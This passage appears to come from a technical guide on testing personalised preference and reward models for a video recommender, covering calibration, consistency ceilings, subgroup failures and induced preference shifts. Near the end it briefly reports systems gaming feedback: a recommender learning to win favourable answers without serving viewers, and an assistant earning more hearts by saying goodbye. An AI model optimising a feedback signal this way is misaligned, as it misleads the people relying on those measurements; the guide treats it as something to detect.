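A service can also test the model on people whose data was left out of training entirely, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does. This shows how well the model works for new users, whereas splitting by date shows how well it works for people the service already has data on.

### Four models at equal cost

To find out whether combining the two sources helped, the service needs to compare the combined model with three others: a population average, a model fitted only to the viewer's choices and a model fitted only to her answers. The comparison should also account for how much data each model gets, because a combined model given ten extra answers may do better just from having more data. In a study that fitted one model to four types of simulated feedback, much of that model's advantage disappeared when every version had the same amount of feedback.

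Suppose that questions put some viewers off and shorten their visits, and that the service estimates the cost of ten questions at 100 logged choices. The fair rival to 200 choices and ten answers is then a model with 300 choices. The results might look like this:

| Model for each viewer | Later plays predicted correctly | Later answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | 60% | 64% |
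| 300 choices | 74% | 63% |
| Ten answers | 61% | 66% |
| 200 choices and ten answers | 72% | 69% |

If the service only wants to forecast plays, it should drop the questions and log more choices. The questions are worth asking if it wants to recommend what people will be glad they watched. To check whether more logging could replace them, it can give the choices-only model 600 choices, then 1,000. If that model still predicts only 63% of answers, the questions are still needed.

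Another test is to predict one person's choices using someone else's weights. If Ben's weights predict Ana's choices as well as her own do, the model hasn't learned anything particular to Ana. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports this test on PRISM and Community Alignment, two public collections of people's choices between AI replies. A person's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another person picked at random. On Community Alignment, where the typical person had supplied about 225 comparisons, removing all the personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For new users, fitting personal weights to five comparisons made predictions about one percentage point less accurate than using the shared weights.

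Such a result could mean that the method can't detect personal tastes, so the researchers also tested it on tastes they had planted. They created artificial users with known and often opposite preferences, and each user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. They then added an artificial preference to the real PRISM data, which raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences that it can represent. It may still miss weaker ones, or ones that depend on the situation, so the original result doesn't show that people want the same things from an assistant. But that result is a good reason to run the swap test before calling a model personal.

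### Log loss and probability calibration

Accuracy counts a prediction of 51% the same as one of 99%. Log loss also takes the model's confidence into account. If p is the predicted chance of a favourable answer, and z is 1 for a favourable answer and 0 otherwise, the loss for one prediction is

−z × log(p) − (1 − z) × log(1 − p)

using natural logarithms. The log loss of the model is the average over all predictions, and lower is better. A prediction of 80% costs 0.22 if the viewer approves of the video and 1.61 if she doesn't. A prediction of 99% costs only 0.01 when it is right but 4.61 when it is wrong. Predicting 50% every time costs 0.69.

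Suppose the model gives 100 videos an 80% chance of approval, and people approve of 60 of them. The log loss is

0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 1.61 = 0.78

which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. If the model had predicted 60% for each video, its log loss would have been 0.67. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, since both models predict approval for every video, so accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

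These predictions are poorly calibrated, because events predicted at 80% happen only 60% of the time. This matters when the service acts on the probability itself. If it starts a video automatically whenever the predicted chance of approval exceeds 75%, it will start many that people don't want.

The usual repair is to adjust the probabilities using held-out data. In the logistic formula, 80% corresponds to log odds of 1.39 and 60% to 0.41, so multiplying the log odds by about 0.3 would correct these predictions. This is the same as lowering β and leaves the order of the videos unchanged. The service should then check the repaired model on fresh data, including predictions near 30% and 50%, because one multiplier may not correct every prediction.

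A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If people approve of 60% of all videos, a model that predicts 60% for every video is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them. Log loss reflects both calibration and how well the model distinguishes between videos, so the service should report it alongside calibration.

Another useful test is whether the model is more accurate when it is more confident. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared an AI reply that used their personal history with one that didn't, and the model predicted their choices from features of the two replies. It was right 72.8% of the time overall, but 83.7% on the half of comparisons where it was most confident and 88.8% on the most confident quarter. An assistant could act on its confident predictions and ask Ana about the others.

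### Why one person's calibration is hard to check

Checking calibration takes many answers. If a person approves of half the videos she sees, the standard error of the rate after n answers is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 20 answers, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so her observed rate could easily fall anywhere from 28% to 72%. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take 400 answers, or almost eight years of weekly questions.

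The shortage is worse than this suggests, because her 20 answers are about videos with different predicted chances of approval. Perhaps only five had a prediction near 80%. If she approves of three of those five, her approval rate is 60%, but even if the model were perfectly calibrated, she would approve of three or fewer 26% of the time.

Even 20 answers about videos that the model rated at 80% would leave doubt about whether it fits the viewer. If she approves of 12, the 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 78%, which just excludes 80%. But a service that checks 1,000 viewers this way should expect about 32 of them to approve of 60% or less even when nothing is wrong with the model, so it shouldn't rebuild the model for each of them.

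The service can check calibration by pooling all predictions near 80% across viewers, then repeat the check for groups where it expects trouble, such as new users or people who watch mostly at night. For a single viewer, it can use partial pooling to estimate a personal correction. Anything it reports about her should include an interval. Some models, such as the Gaussian processes that Benavoli and Azzimonti recommend, help with this by estimating uncertainty along with the utilities.

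### The limit set by a person's own inconsistency

Repeated questions give an estimate of the best accuracy that any model could achieve. If a person gives the same answer twice with probability a, and every question is equally hard for her, that limit is

(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

This reverses the earlier calculation, in which a repeat rate of 68% implied a limit of about 80%. The limit is higher than the repeat rate because a slip in either answer can make the two differ, while a perfect model makes no slips. *TripScore* (2025) applies a similar correction to judgements of travel plans with three possible verdicts. Pairs of annotators agreed 72% of the time, which implies a limit of about 84%. That calculation assumes that everyone is aiming at the same right verdict, so a model of one person's taste needs repeat answers from that person instead.

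Real questions aren't equally hard. Suppose the viewer always gives the same answer about half the pairs and guesses on the other half. Her repeat rate and the best achievable accuracy are both 75%, but the formula gives 85%. The true limit can be as low as the repeat rate or as high as the formula's result.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports one of the better recent results, an accuracy of 72.8%, and describes it as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their strong preferences. If 73.9% is the true repeat rate, the highest achievable accuracy is between 74% and 85%, so the model may be almost at that limit or may still have 12 points to gain. The repeat rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 46 comparisons.

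For ratings, the equivalent limit is a minimum error that researchers call the magic barrier. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, asked people to rate film trailers several times. Only 35% gave constant ratings, about half used two different scores, and 15% used three or more. The best possible model predicts each person's average rating for each trailer, and its remaining error is

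√(average variance of the repeated ratings)

This error varies by chance as well. If repeated ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a perfect model has an expected error of about 0.6, but its error on 20 ratings could be between 0.4 and 0.8. Jasberg and Sizov compared three recommenders and found that their ranking changed from one round of ratings to another, even though one of the three was the best possible by construction. If the errors of two good models differ only slightly on one viewer's ratings, the service has little reason to prefer either model.

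Some studies report a model's accuracy as a share of people's own consistency. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) collected more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 people to build "digital twins", AI models that imitate a particular person. When people answered some questions again, their two sets of answers matched with an average score of 81.7%, with partial credit for near misses on numerical questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins scored 71.7%, or about 88% of that figure. In another study, twins built from interviews and surveys reached 86% of people's own consistency. These ratios make the models seem closer to perfect than they are, because a ratio can exceed 100%. If a person repeats her answers 68% of the time, a model of her could still be 80% accurate, which is 118% of her consistency.

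The service should estimate the limit and test the model on different answers, or chance errors in one will affect the other. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits the people who labelled each item into two groups for this reason. If a model beats the limit by more than chance allows, the researchers take it as a sign that the limit may be too low, test answers may have leaked into training, or the two calculations may not match. When a question is repeated, the viewer will seem too consistent if she remembers her first answer, and too erratic if her taste has changed in the meantime.

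### Gains on average and losses for some

Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 74% for 900 viewers and lowers it from 70% to 50% for the other 100. Average accuracy rises to 71.6%, so the new model looks like an improvement even though it is much less accurate for one viewer in ten.

Choosing a method by its average accuracy can give an individual user a worse model than another method would. One data set in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has eight simulated users, including one whose preferences match the majority vote only 33% of the time. A shared model failed this user, but a separate model for each user fitted them well. The method with the best average accuracy, which learns from all users together, fitted them only partly.

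Dong and colleagues also estimate how much personalisation could help by subtracting a shared model's accuracy from the person's own consistency. If a shared model predicts Ana's choices correctly 75% of the time and her consistency is 80%, a personal model can gain at most five points. For five real people who judged summaries of online posts, the majority vote already matched each person's choices 81–87% of the time, and personal models added little, whereas the unusual simulated user had far more to gain.

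Fitting a model to one person can also make it worse in other ways. When Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on individual simulated users, its accuracy at recognising safe and well-reasoned replies fell by as much as 20%. A test of Ana's model should therefore include cases where the reply must be correct and safe whatever she prefers.

Recent benchmarks rarely report results for individual people, and the users in Dong and colleagues' clearest example are simulated. *Personalized RewardBench* has only one question per user, so it can't show whether a model fits anyone consistently. Its main results also come from models that received no information about the user. The best of these picked the reply written to suit that user 76% of the time in one subject area, so a model can reach that accuracy without personalising. The researchers suggest that personal requirements partly overlap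 with what most people want. The suitable replies were also rated slightly more helpful in general, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the others.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) separately measures, across 19 preregistered studies, how close each digital twin's answers are to its human's and how well the twins capture differences between people. Suppose Ana, Ben and a friend rate a documentary 5, 4 and 3, and a model predicts 4 for all three. Its average error is two thirds of a point on a scale with a range of four, which counts as 83% accuracy, but it misses every difference between their ratings.

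A service should publish the spread of results as well as the average, including the share of people for whom the new model is worse. With 20 answers per person, the new model will seem worse for many people by chance. Splitting each person's held-out answers in half helps, because a model that is really worse for someone will tend to do worse on both halves. The service can then keep the old model for those people or ask them more questions.

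### Testing again once a system optimises for the model

A model that passes all these tests can still fail when a recommender starts using it to pick the highest-scoring items. Suppose a viewer has a 60% chance of liking each of 100 new documentaries, and the model's predictions are right on average but have random errors of about 10 percentage points. The highest of the 100 predictions will typically be around 85%. The service recommends that documentary, but the viewer has only a 60% chance of liking it. The earlier test would miss this because it covered videos that the old system had chosen.

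The service therefore needs to run a live experiment, randomly assigning viewers to the old and new systems and then asking both groups about what they watched. Comparing predicted satisfaction isn't enough, because the new system selects videos for which that prediction is high. Comparing engagement could also miss the effect, since the policy that greatly raised utility in Besbes and colleagues' model slightly lowered engagement.

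Real answers can also stop measuring what the service intended. If it trains on "Was this worth your time?", the recommender may learn to favour programmes that feel worthy when they end, just as Meta's assistant earned more hearts by saying goodbye. To detect this, the service should keep some questions out of training. It could ask a random sample of viewers a week later whether they are still glad they watched a programme or would rather have spent the evening differently. If favourable answers to the trained question rise from 60% to 70% while the share of people who are still glad a week later stays at 55%, the recommender has learned to produce favourable answers without serving viewers any better.

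A check question loses its value if the service uses it too often. A team that builds 20 versions and keeps the one with the best check score is optimising for that score, even though no model has trained on it. The team can reserve the question for a final decision between two versions and replace it occasionally.

AI judges are a poor substitute for asking people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the reply that used their personal history in 45% of the comparisons where they had a clear preference. An AI judge chose it in 67% and a reward model in 81%, so either would have overstated the benefit of personalisation. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) also found that personalised replies benefited people only marginally, and that some open-source models wrote worse replies when they personalised them. But the same three people judged all the replies, so the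 study doesn't show how the intended readers would have felt.

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a model's benchmark score predicts how well the model works when used to pick the best of several replies or to train an assistant. Its scores predicted this better than scores from earlier benchmarks did. However, the researchers judged the final replies against the same kind of personal requirements they used to build the benchmark. If those requirements leave out something people care about, neither the benchmark nor the evaluation of the replies will measure it.

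### Following tastes or shifting them

A model can also become more accurate because its recommendations have changed what the viewer prefers, as they might after a year of mostly comedy. Such a change is called an induced preference shift. Her log and her answers are not enough to distinguish it from a change that would have happened anyway.

The service can measure the shift by giving a second, randomly chosen group of viewers a more varied selection. Every few months it shows both groups the same set of programmes in random order and asks which they prefer. Suppose the share choosing comedy rises from 50% to 65% among viewers with the usual recommendations and from 50% to 55% among those with the varied selection. The five-point rise in the second group may come from the season or the news. The extra ten points in the first group are the effect of the usual recommendations compared with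 variety. The test needs a common set because everyday viewing would mostly reflect what each group was offered.

Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, which used parallel groups in a similar way. People chose songs by unknown artists from a list the site ranked by earlier downloads. Different songs became hits in groups with identical starting conditions, and a song's quality, measured in a control group, was a poor predictor of its popularity. This is good evidence that exposure changes choices, but weaker evidence that it changes tastes, because people may have downloaded whatever was at the top without coming to like it more.

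*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) shows how much the choice of yardstick matters. In simulations, the researchers trained one recommender without restriction and penalised another for shifting people's preferences. They then scored both against three versions of the same people's preferences:

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty for shifts |
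|---|---|---|
| As they became under that recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| As they were at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| As they would have become under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

An ordinary test uses the first row, where the unrestricted recommender scores highest. Its recommendations had almost no value when judged by people's original preferences. The simulated people changed according to rules the researchers had chosen, so the numbers don't measure how much real recommenders shift people's tastes.

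Whoever sets the penalty must also decide which changes in taste are unwelcome. If the viewer discovers documentaries through the service and comes to love them, her original preferences are the wrong standard. Random recommendations would also shape her taste, so they aren't neutral. The service can show her how her viewing has changed over the year and ask whether she is happy with the change. Her answer may reflect the shift in her taste, so a preference for variety that she stated at the start is also useful evidence.

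### Warning signs and responses

| Warning sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is close to 100%, or above the limit set by repeated answers | Test data has leaked into training, or the limit is wrong | Check the formatting, split by date and estimate the limit on separate answers |
| Another person's weights predict her choices as well as her own | The model is not personal | Use the shared model and collect more answers from her |
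| The combined model loses to a choices-only model of equal cost at predicting later answers | The questions are not earning their cost | Change the questions or ask fewer |
| People approve of 60% of the videos predicted at 80% | Overconfidence | Adjust the probabilities on pooled data and test them again |
| The average improves, but the same people lose in both halves of their data | The model fails a minority | Keep the old model for them and look for what they share |
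| Predicted satisfaction rises, but real answers do not | The recommender is selecting the model's errors | Ask random questions about the top recommendations and retrain |
| The trained question improves, but the untrained one does not | The system has learned to produce the answer | Give the trained question less weight and review what it measures |
| Her tastes narrow more than those of similar viewers with a varied selection | The recommendations are shifting her preferences | Restore variety and ask whether she welcomes the change |
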